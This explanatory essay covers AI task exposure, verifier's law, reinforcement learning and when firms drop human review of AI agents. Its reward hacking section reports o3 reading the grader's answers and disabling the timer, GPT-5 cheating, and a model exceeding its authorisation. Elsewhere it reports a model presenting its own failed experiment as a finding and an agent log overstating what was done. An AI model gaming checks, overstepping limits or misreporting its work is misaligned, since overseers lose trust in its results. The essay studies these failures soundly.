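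To separate the two, Yin and Ogut rebuilt the score with each occupation weighted by its share of the workforce. This removed 45% of the association with projected job growth. In a separate analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024, they replaced Anthropic's consumer data with its data from business customers and kept everything else the same. The estimated effect changed sign at every release that had both kinds of data, which makes it hard to treat as a fixed property of an occupation. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better evidence of how AI helps the people who use it than of how it replaces workers in general.

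Another way to find out what AI can do in a job is to ask the person who does it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June 2026 Economic Index and linked their answers to samples of their sessions. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. These estimates, which Anthropic calls reported exposure, were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, and they rose with both. Nearly six in ten respondents gave a higher estimate for the next twelve months than for today.

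Workers know things about their jobs that a rater reading a one-line task description doesn't. People with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, and many respondents said that AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the context. But computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the sample, and the survey left out people who seldom use Claude. People who delegated more also thought AI could do more. They may have learned this from experience or delegated because they already believed it.

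### Is routine work still the most exposed?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) finds that the work most directly exposed to chatbots is mainly routine. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) finds that data scientists, editors and mathematicians rank highest, and presents this as a challenge to the routine hypothesis.

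Bouquet and Sheffi's contribution was to weight tasks by how often people do them. O*NET asks workers how frequently they do each task, and the study converts the answers into times per year, for example 260 for a daily task. If μ is the yearly count for task k, its share of an occupation's work is

π_k = μ_k / (sum of μ over all the occupation's tasks)

They combined these shares with employment data and the labels from *GPTs are GPTs*, and had a language model sort the tasks into routine and non-routine. E1 tasks, which a chatbot alone can speed up, made up 15% of all work, and 67.4% of that was routine cognitive. E2 tasks, which a chatbot can speed up only with additional software, made up 42% of all work, and 70.3% of that was non-routine cognitive. Across both labels, exposed work that was routine cognitive made up about 21% of all work, and exposed work that was non-routine cognitive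 made up about 34%.

These figures depend on some strong assumptions. The formula counts a two-minute task and a two-hour task equally if people do them equally often, which probably understates non-routine work. The language model's sorting also matched an established measure much less closely for routine cognitive work (R² of 0.25) than for non-routine cognitive work (R² of 0.58), so routine cognitive work, the category that matters most here, is one of the less certain.

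Gao and Huang had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. A fixed table converts each pair of ratings into a score, called the automation index. An activity with the top feasibility rating scores 1.0 if its harm rating is 1 or 2, 0.3 if it is 4, and zero if it is 5. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, so a task with four activities at 1.0 and one at zero scores zero, although the average is 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

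Data scientists came first with 0.71, followed by editors with 0.70 and mathematicians with 0.69. All three work with symbols on a computer, where they can usually correct mistakes. But typists came fourth, and data entry keyers and proofreaders were also in the top fifteen, so the ranking doesn't show that routine office work has become safe. Gao and Huang chose the values in the table themselves. The order of occupations hardly changed when they tried stricter and looser values, but every version relied on the language models' ratings, which this didn't test.

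The two findings are compatible, partly because an occupation can rank high in exposure but account for little of the total exposed work. Suppose the insurer has 90 clerks doing routine work and 10 data scientists, and AI could do half of the clerks' work and 70% of the data scientists'. The data scientists rank higher, but the exposed work equals 45 clerks' jobs and 7 data scientists' jobs, so 87% of it is routine.

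The studies also cover different technologies. Bouquet and Sheffi's result about routine work is for a chatbot by itself, whereas Gao and Huang asked whether AI agents could carry out an activity on their own. Agents use tools, so E2 describes them better than E1, and E2 work is mostly non-routine in Bouquet and Sheffi's data too. On this reading, the old sorting fits the chatbots of 2023 fairly well but agents badly. However, the labels date from 2023, and a task that needed special software then may not need it now.

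### Whether anyone checks the output

A task can score high on any of these measures even if a person has to check every output. Eloundou and colleagues, like Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, measured only the time a worker could save, and they wrote that the need for human oversight was hard to predict. Their human raters and GPT-4 also tended to disagree about tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement.

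Observed exposure gives more weight to automated use, which appears to bring it closer to measuring unreviewed work, but automated use can still include review. Anthropic's Economic Index classes a conversation as automated even if the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, having evidently read the first version. The survey question about what AI could do "entirely on its own" is about ability, so a claims handler could truthfully answer "nearly all" while still approving every payment. The same report rates how much Claude decides for itself, which is different from whether someone looks at the result.

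Frey and Osborne noted in 2013 that algorithms might only advise human operators in critical settings such as intensive care, but would make the decisions themselves elsewhere. They left this distinction out of their score, but Gao and Huang included something like it in theirs. Gao and Huang define their index for a single activity as the probability that it will lose all human involvement within one to three years. They cap the index at 0.3 when a failure could lead to a lawsuit, because they assume a firm would then keep a person as reviewer, and they leave it to later work to calibrate the cap against insurance and settlement data.

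## How reinforcement learning changes which tasks can be automated

Machine learning gets around Polanyi's paradox by inferring rules from examples. With reinforcement learning (RL), the developer needs only a way to score attempts at the work, not examples of it done well.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to fix faults in software such as the insurer's claims app. The model has already learned from a huge amount of text and code, so it can fix a fault some of the time. Training then goes like this:

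1. The developer builds a task environment. It contains a copy of an app with a known fault, the tools an engineer would use, and an instruction to fix the fault.
2. The model makes an attempt, reading files, editing code and running commands until it decides that it has finished. It tries the same fault several times, and the attempts differ because the model makes its choices partly at random.
3. An automatic grader scores each attempt. Here it runs a set of tests on the repaired app and gives a 1 if they all pass and a 0 if any fails.
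4. An algorithm updates the model by changing the numbers inside it, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. The developer repeats the process with thousands of other faults.

In one common version of the update, the algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same fault:

A_i = s_i − s̄

Here s_i is the score of attempt i, and s̄ is the average score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The algorithm makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that fault. Training therefore works best on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Partial marks also help, because the grader can then give different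 scores to eight failed attempts.

Scoring each attempt has to be cheap because reinforcement learning needs so many scores. For example, if a developer has 5,000 faults, runs 16 attempts at each, and goes through the whole set ten times, there would be 800,000 attempts to score. A person who took two minutes to grade each one would need almost 27,000 hours, which would cost 800,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. Tests that cost a tenth of a cent per attempt would cost 800 euros in total.

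No one tells the model how to find a fault, and the grader contains no method for finding one either, since it only runs tests. Polanyi's paradox is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for ordinary programming. An engineer who can't explain how they track down a fault can usually still say what the app should do once it works. Someone still has to write rules, but they now describe the result, so a forecaster needs to know whether software can score that result rather than whether someone can state the method.

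A task is gradeable if software can score attempts at it cheaply, which lets a developer train a model on it with reinforcement learning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly distinguishes measurable from non-measurable work.

### Wei's argument about verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known argument for this new dividing line in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but checking the solution is quick. A team may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can check in a few minutes whether it works.

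Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientist can think of a hypothesis in an afternoon that takes years to test. For some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify in this sense:

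- There is an objectively right or wrong answer, or at least people agree on what a good one is.
- Checking one answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The check has little noise, so that a high score nearly always means a good answer.
- The score is continuous, so that it can rank answers by quality.

The insurer's software tests meet the first four conditions fairly well, and meet the fifth only if the grader counts how many tests pass. A decision about which kind of insurance to launch next year fails nearly all five conditions. The insurer would have to wait years for the score, and couldn't easily separate the effect of the decision's quality from the effects of the weather or the economy.

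Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Having the answer makes a hard-to-mark competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests make code easier to check. So gradeability, like routineness, depends partly on what firms do to the task. Writing tests makes coding tasks more suitable for RL, roughly as controlling the environment made warehouse tasks more suitable for robots.

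The law is limited as a forecast because it gives no dates and is hard to refute. It covers only "solvable" tasks, so if AI can't do an easily verified task, a defender can say that AI will do it later or that the task has no solution. The law is more useful for ranking tasks. If two tasks are equally hard for people, it predicts that AI will first master the one that is easier to grade.

This ranking applies to training, not to human review, as the 900-digit sum shows. Addition is completely routine and software can grade it instantly, but a person checking the answer without a computer would have to redo the whole sum.

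### Where the old and new forecasts differ

Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of task.

| | Gradeable | Not gradeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Matching an invoice. Software can compare the agent's decisions with the right ones for past invoices. **Both forecasts:** machines do it. | Counting the boxes in a delivery. The procedure is simple, but scoring a count means counting again. **Old forecast:** machines do it. **New forecast:** RL doesn't help. |
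| **Non-routine** | Fixing a fault in the app, or proving a theorem. **Old forecast:** people do it with help from computers. **New forecast:** agents learn to do it. | Deciding which kind of insurance to launch next. **Both forecasts:** people do it, perhaps with help from AI. |

The disagreement about counting boxes matters less than it seems, because if someone can write down the whole procedure, an engineer can build a scanner that follows it without training anything. RL adds to the tasks that machines could already do. The sensible combined forecast is that a machine can eventually do a task if people can codify either its method or its result.

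Handling an insurance claim involves tasks from more than one cell. Comparing the claim with the policy limit is routine and gradeable, but deciding whether a customer's odd story is true is neither, because the insurer often never finds out which customers lied. The insurer could train a model to agree with its experienced handlers, but the model would also learn to make their mistakes.

The important disagreement between the old and new forecasts is about non-routine work that can be graded, above all software and mathematics, and here the new forecast has done much better. Frey and Osborne expected creativity to protect mathematicians from automation, and mathematicians can't write down how to have an idea for a proof. But software can check their results, either by comparing a final answer with the known one or by testing a formal proof line by line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces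 the company's model of that name, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides broader evidence. The research group found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check whether an answer is correct. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their RL training on that kind of set-up, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change.

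Wei's argument predicts this pattern, but gradeability may not be the only cause. Developers chose to focus on programming and mathematics, and they had other reasons to do so. Programmers are expensive, many work at AI companies, and there is a lot of code online to train on. Invoice processing is gradeable too, but there is no comparable measure of how fast models are improving at it.

### Evidence from November 2026

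METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

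The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that task difficulty for AI barely rises as the human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

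A long time horizon is also weak evidence that a firm can drop its review. A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length, and no insurer would pay claims without review at that failure rate.

METR also tested work that is hard to score. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then judged, and to grade philosophical arguments. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This makes the new forecast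 hard to test, because whatever makes a task hard to score in training also makes progress on it hard to measure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a similar division in the company's own research. Agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. More detailed figures from OpenAI fit the new forecast less well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Inference code seems more gradeable than training-run checks, because software can measure whether it works and how fast it runs. So a good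 grader may make a task trainable without making it easy, and a forecaster who ranked these two tasks by gradeability alone would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Real work also seems harder than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside two AI companies with the length estimated from benchmark scores. The estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap may be partly because someone has already made benchmark tasks gradeable, with clear instructions and a definite end.

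Epoch AI studied this gap by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Any reader who knew how the experiment worked would have seen the mistake, but a grader that only checked whether the report contained a finding would have passed it.

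*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and struggle to pick out the main findings.

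These results support the new forecast, but two details weaken that evidence. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from its collection because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If it removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will be the ones models fail. And if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which does not suggest that progress on open-ended work has stalled.

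### Reward hacking

The training loop makes high-scoring attempts more likely, however they earned the score. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model that has to make the claims app pass its tests could repair the fault, or it could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Both attempts score 1, so the update reinforces them equally.

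Rewarding a model for passing tests that it can cheat is most dangerous on hard tasks. If one in a thousand attempts to fix a very difficult fault is a real repair, and one in a hundred is a cheat that passes the tests, then ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are cheats, and the model mostly learns to cheat.

In June 2025, METR described a case in which it asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast version of a piece of code. Instead, o3 searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and submitted it. It also disabled part of the mechanism that timed the code. This happened in a test rather than in training, but we would expect a model that had learned to pursue high scores in training to behave this way. When METR had an AI review the reasoning of a later model, GPT-5, the review "detected many cases of the model cheating", according to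 METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Developers can reduce such behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but overstepping a boundary is a fairly visible shortcut. It is much harder to notice code that passes every test but fails in a situation nobody tested.

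### Easy to grade in training, hard to check in use

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a firm may still need to check its work on a gradeable task. One reason is that the grader often relies on information that exists only in training. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that anyone can verify as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with tests, from problems that require privileged information to verify, such as competition mathematics with an answer key.

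Suppose a developer trains an agent on 50,000 old insurance claims whose correct outcomes the insurer eventually established. Software can grade the agent by comparing its decisions with the recorded outcomes. A new claim has no recorded outcome, so the insurer has no automatic way to check the agent's decision. When an agent fixes software, however, the insurer can run the same kind of tests on each new fix that the developer ran in training. The insurer therefore has a better reason to drop human review for software fixes than for claims, even though fixing software is less routine.

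Tests measure only part of what people want from code. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, models fix real software faults and tests check their fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. A firm that merged such changes without review would gradually accumulate code that is hard to maintain.

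The training grader also becomes less reliable when it is reused as a check at work. Before training, passing the tests is good evidence that a fix is sound, because most ways of passing them involve a real repair. Training then searches through hundreds of thousands of attempts for anything that passes, so the model gets better at passing tests as well as at fixing faults, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of a sound fix. The insurer would learn more from a check that wasn't used in training, such as its own tests, which the agent can't read or change.

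### Can a model do the grading?

Developers increasingly use models as graders, which is a serious objection to the strict division between gradeable and other tasks. One model writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and another model, the judge, marks each attempt against it. For a letter refusing a claim, the rubric might require naming the relevant clause of the policy, explaining how to complain, and avoiding legal jargon. The judge's marks then replace test results in the training loop.

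If rubrics work well, they could make almost any written task gradeable, including many in the right-hand column of the table. This fits Wei's point that preparation can make a task easier to verify. If rubrics were working, we would expect gains like the recent ones on METR's hard-to-score tasks and Epoch AI's office work, but neither result separates the effect of rubrics from other changes between models.

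How far this can go depends on how good the judges are, and the November results raise doubts about them. METR's models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which is what a judge has to do. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that bias would reward a model for writing like the judge, and training would amplify the bias. Its scores would then fail Wei's condition that a high score should nearly always mean a good answer.

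Training also makes judging harder. A judge might mark 95% of ordinary letters correctly, but training pushes the model towards letters the judge marks highly, including those it overrates. A judge that is reliable on human writing may therefore become much less reliable on the writing of a model trained on that judge's marks.

A judge that sees only the text also can't detect some errors. The refusal letter could name the right clause, explain the complaints procedure in plain language, and still be wrong because the pipe did burst on the date the customer gave. A judge can use the rubric to grade how the letter is written, but not whether the decision to refuse was correct.

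The objection shows that gradeability is a matter of degree. Tasks graded by running the product are near the high end, followed by tasks graded against a known answer, then tasks graded by a judge's opinion. As with routine tasks, a forecaster has to place each task on the scale before seeing whether it gets automated, or the new forecast will be circular too.

Rubrics may also widen the gap between what agents can do and what firms can check. An insurer might soon have an agent that writes excellent refusal letters because it was trained using a model's scores on millions of its drafts. The insurer can check real letters with a similar model, but that model may miss the same errors as the one used in training. If the insurer wants independent evidence that a refusal is right, a person will have to look at the claim.

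## When it pays a firm to drop human review

Having a person look at a claim costs money, so the insurer has to decide whether the errors that person would catch are worth the price. That depends on five quantities:

- p is the probability that the agent's output is wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer catches.
- H is the harm an uncaught error does, in money.
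- s is the borne share, the part of that harm that falls on the firm.
- r is the cost of having a person check one output.

A reviewer finds an error with probability p·d, and each error found saves the firm s·H. Review therefore pays when

p · d · s · H > r

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the decision can go for three of the insurer's tasks.

| Task | p | d | H | s | Review saves the firm | r | The firm's choice |
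|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice | 1% | 0.8 | $50 | 1 | $0.40 | $2 | No review |
| Making a tested software change | 5% | 0.5 | $500 | 1 | $12.50 | $30 | No review |
| Refusing a claim | 5% | 0.6 | $20,000 | 0.1 | $60 | $100 | No review |

The insurer saves money by dropping review in all three cases. A wrong invoice is rare and costs little. A faulty software change costs more, but the tests have already caught the obvious faults, and an engineer who reads the change finds only half of the rest.

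Refusing a claim is different because the customer bears most of the harm. A $100 review prevents $600 of harm on average, but only $60 of that would have fallen on the insurer. The insurer therefore drops the review, even though keeping it would be better for society overall. With these numbers, the insurer would keep the review only if it bore more than a sixth of the harm, and its share depends largely on law and liability.

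The inequality leaves out some costs of review. The firm has to pay to redo faulty work, and a reviewer may reject good work. If each faulty software change costs $100 to redo, catching one saves the insurer $400 instead of $500, and the average saving from review falls from $12.50 to $10. It also leaves out the value of what the firm learns about p from review, but the firm can learn this cheaply from a sampled audit. Checking one invoice in twenty costs an average of 10 cents across all invoices.

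### What changes if the task is routine

Whether a task is routine affects the decision only through p and r. An agent may make fewer errors when it can follow a clear rule, and a reviewer can check the output faster by comparing it with that rule. The reviewer may also catch more errors for the same money, which is equivalent to a check of the same quality costing less. The stakes don't depend on whether the task is routine, since the same matching procedure can release a payment of fifty dollars or five million. Who bears the loss doesn't depend on it either.

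Making a task more routine can be a reason to keep reviewing it, because a lower p weakens the case for review but a lower r strengthens it. The $2 check in the table takes a clerk about four minutes at $30 an hour, perhaps because the clerk has to find the documents. If the software displays them side by side and the check takes 20 seconds, it costs about 17 cents. The insurer should then keep the review if the quick check still catches 80% of errors, because it saves 40 cents.

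A firm can also apply the inequality to individual outputs instead of to the average. Suppose that a tenth of invoices are unusual, and that the agent gets 8% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the others. The overall error rate is still about 1%. Reviewing an unusual invoice saves $3.20 on average, more than the $2 it costs, but reviewing an ordinary one saves only 8 cents. The insurer should have a person review the unusual invoices and let the rest through without review, much as Sage Intacct's customers do when they set a tolerance.

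### Errors that spread

One error can also cause others, though the discussion so far has assumed that each does its harm alone. If an agent adds a faulty function to the claims app, its later changes may rely on that function. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a purchasing agent that acts on a vendor's misleading page and places forty orders before anyone looks. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

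They model the average cost per action, T, when a firm leaves a share a of an agent's actions unreviewed:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing one action (written r above), and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread. The parameter β measures how much errors spread. If β is 1.5 and the firm reviews nothing, the average action does 2.5 times as much harm as it would if errors didn't spread.

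To find the cheapest a, consider what happens when the firm drops a little more review. For each extra unreviewed action, it saves c_r but suffers additional harm of h(1 + 2βa), which grows as a increases. The firm should keep dropping reviews until the two are equal. Solving c_r = h(1 + 2βa) gives

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

If h is a third of c_r and β is 1.5, a* is 0.67, so the firm should review a third of the actions. Darapaneni and colleagues give 0.78 for this case, but that value is for h at 0.3 of c_r. If h is 0.8 of c_r, a* is 0.08 and the firm should review nearly every action. If h is at least as large as c_r, the firm should review every action.

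Darapaneni and colleagues' formula shows that full autonomy sometimes pays even when errors spread, although they also write that it doesn't. With β at 1.5, a* reaches 1 once h is a quarter of c_r or less, and the firm should then review nothing.

The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. A rough correction is to let h stand only for the harm that review would prevent, p·d·s·H. For software changes, h is then $12.50 and c_r is $30, so a* is 0.47. The insurer should therefore review slightly more than half of its software changes, whereas under the simple inequality it would review none. Invoices still need no review, because h is only a fifth of c_r. For refusals, β is probably close to zero, since wrongly refusing one customer's claim doesn't usually cause another wrong refusal. That would change if the agent used its own past decisions as precedents.

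Nobody has estimated h or β for a working agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so these shares are only illustrations. The model also treats all actions as identical, but the insurer would do better to choose which half of the software changes to review, starting with the code that later changes will depend on.

### Will checking become too expensive?

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy and predict that more and more AI work will go unchecked. They argue that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simplest version of their model, these costs are

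cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t / E

Tasks range from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. K combines computing power with the knowledge available to train AI. In the second formula, w is the checker's wage, E is the checker's experience, which makes checking quicker, and t is how long the truth about an output takes to emerge.

Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage w. They can afford to verify the result if that costs less than a verification budget B, the most they would pay for safety. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The examples are from the imaginary insurer.

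| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices when a check takes 20 seconds |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Refusing a disputed claim |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a customer's burst pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding which kind of insurance to launch next |

As K grows, tasks move from the bottom half of the table to the top half. A task is cheap to automate if i is less than w·K, so doubling K doubles the share of such tasks, up to 100%. Nothing in the model makes verification cheaper at the same pace.

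Verification may even become more expensive. People gain experience by doing measurable work or practising on simulated tasks, and they gradually lose it. In the long run, their experience, E, is proportional to how much they practise. If practice falls by half because agents take over the work junior staff used to learn from, E eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They add that experts who correct an agent's work produce training data that helps automate the experts' own tasks.

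They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work. This supports the claim that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but it doesn't show that those who miss this training will later be worse at checking.

The prediction depends heavily on the formulas' assumptions. K can grow without limit, and if it grows enough, every task becomes cheap to automate. Verification gets cheaper only through experience, lower wages or faster feedback, and nothing in the model improves these automatically. Catalini and colleagues discuss tools that make agents' work easier to inspect, which would reduce t. If such tools improved as fast as AI did, the gap wouldn't have to widen. The model therefore shows what follows if checking improves slowly,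 but whether it will is an empirical question.

Their use of t is also debatable, because it measures how long the truth takes to emerge, which can be much longer than the review itself. If a customer's appeal takes a year to settle, the formula makes the refusal extremely expensive to verify, even though a claims handler can read the file in an hour or two for $100. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever approves an output is responsible for it until the truth comes out. That makes sense for an investment that nobody can judge for ten years, but much less sense for a claim whose photographs and plumber's report are already in the file.

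The name "runaway risk" can also mislead. If B is the most a firm would pay for a check, it equals p·d·s·H, and any task that fails the inequality belongs in this zone once AI can do it cheaply. That would make the invoice with the $2 check a runaway risk, although its expected loss is only 50 cents. The zone includes both tasks that aren't worth anyone's time to check and tasks, like refusals, that firms leave unchecked while other people bear the losses.

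Catalini and colleagues distinguish these cases when they extend the model to include the share of harm that a deployer bears, which is the same quantity as s. They also give a reason, missing from the inequality, why firms check too little. A firm that verifies its agents' work pays the whole cost, but other firms can use the tools and safety knowledge it produces.

### Checking only the end of a chain

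A firm can also save on review by checking a sequence of steps once, at the end. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call consecutive steps done by AI a "chain" in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, and AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist then checks the report and presents it, but nobody checks the data or the analysis separately.

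The check is a fixed cost of the chain, so an extra step doesn't require another check, but it gives the AI one more chance to fail. Suppose that checking a report costs $20, that the AI gets both the analysis and the report right 90% of the time, and that it starts again after every failure. Checking then costs $20/0.9 = $22.22 per good report on average. If the data scientist finds the data by hand for $5, the total is $27.22. If the AI finds the data instead, and gets that step right 95% of the time, the total is $20/(0.9 × 0.95) = $23.39.

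Having the AI find the data is therefore cheaper, even if the data scientist would be the cheaper choice if that step were considered alone, for instance because checking the AI's data separately would cost $8. Because a chain saves a check, it can reverse the result economists normally expect, which is that each step goes to whoever does it at the lowest cost.

Whether anyone reviews a step therefore depends partly on the steps next to it. People may check a simple, routine step because a colleague needs its output next, but never see a harder step in the middle of a chain. A forecast that scores each task separately will miss this effect.

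Demirer and colleagues tested their theory on American occupations. They combined the exposure labels from *GPTs are GPTs* with Anthropic's usage data, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be next to each other in that order. Occupations whose exposed tasks were scattered used AI for fewer of them. AI was also more likely to do a task in occupations where it did the neighbouring tasks than to do a similar task in occupations where it didn't. These results fit the theory, but a language model estimated the order of the tasks, and the data don't record whether anyone checked the work between steps.

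The theory also predicts sudden changes. Small improvements in a model may make no difference for a while, until one more makes a much longer chain worthwhile and the firm drops several intermediate checks at once.

The calculation above optimistically assumes that the final check catches every error. A report that uses the wrong year's data can still read well, so the detection rate probably falls as chains get longer, while the errors accumulate. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent in a chain loses 3% of what the user intended, five agents lose 14% and ten lose 26%. They recommend that at least one agent in every chain check its work against an independent source.

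### How well people check

Experiments suggest that d is often well below 1. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarises the older research. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when checking took less effort or when mistakes mattered more. So a firm that makes checking easier may improve both r and d.

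In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Unlike explanations of the answer, these features reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. In a study of pathology, time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent. Jarmak warns that nearly all such research predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to those agents.

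*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. Participant and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

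These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's failure to notice them, so they aren't estimates of d. But they do show that a person can read the record and still accept a wrong result. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The interface reduced r and left d about the same, which strengthens the case for review. But a firm that judged its reviewers by their confidence would overestimate how much they catch. The study had twelve participants, so all these estimates are very uncertain.

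*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studied an earlier point of review, where a coding agent proposes a plan and a developer approves it. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some of this was sensible, as with another developer who spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

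The researchers then built a system for reviewing plans and tried it with 16 developers. Participants focused more of their changes on what the software should do and how to verify it, and they felt more in control, but they took longer. That suggests a higher d at a higher r, although the evidence that people caught more errors is only indirect. Felder and colleagues also cite a study linking repeated exposure to agents' pull requests with more approvals and fewer comments on the code. Reviewers may have grown careless or learned that the agents were usually right.

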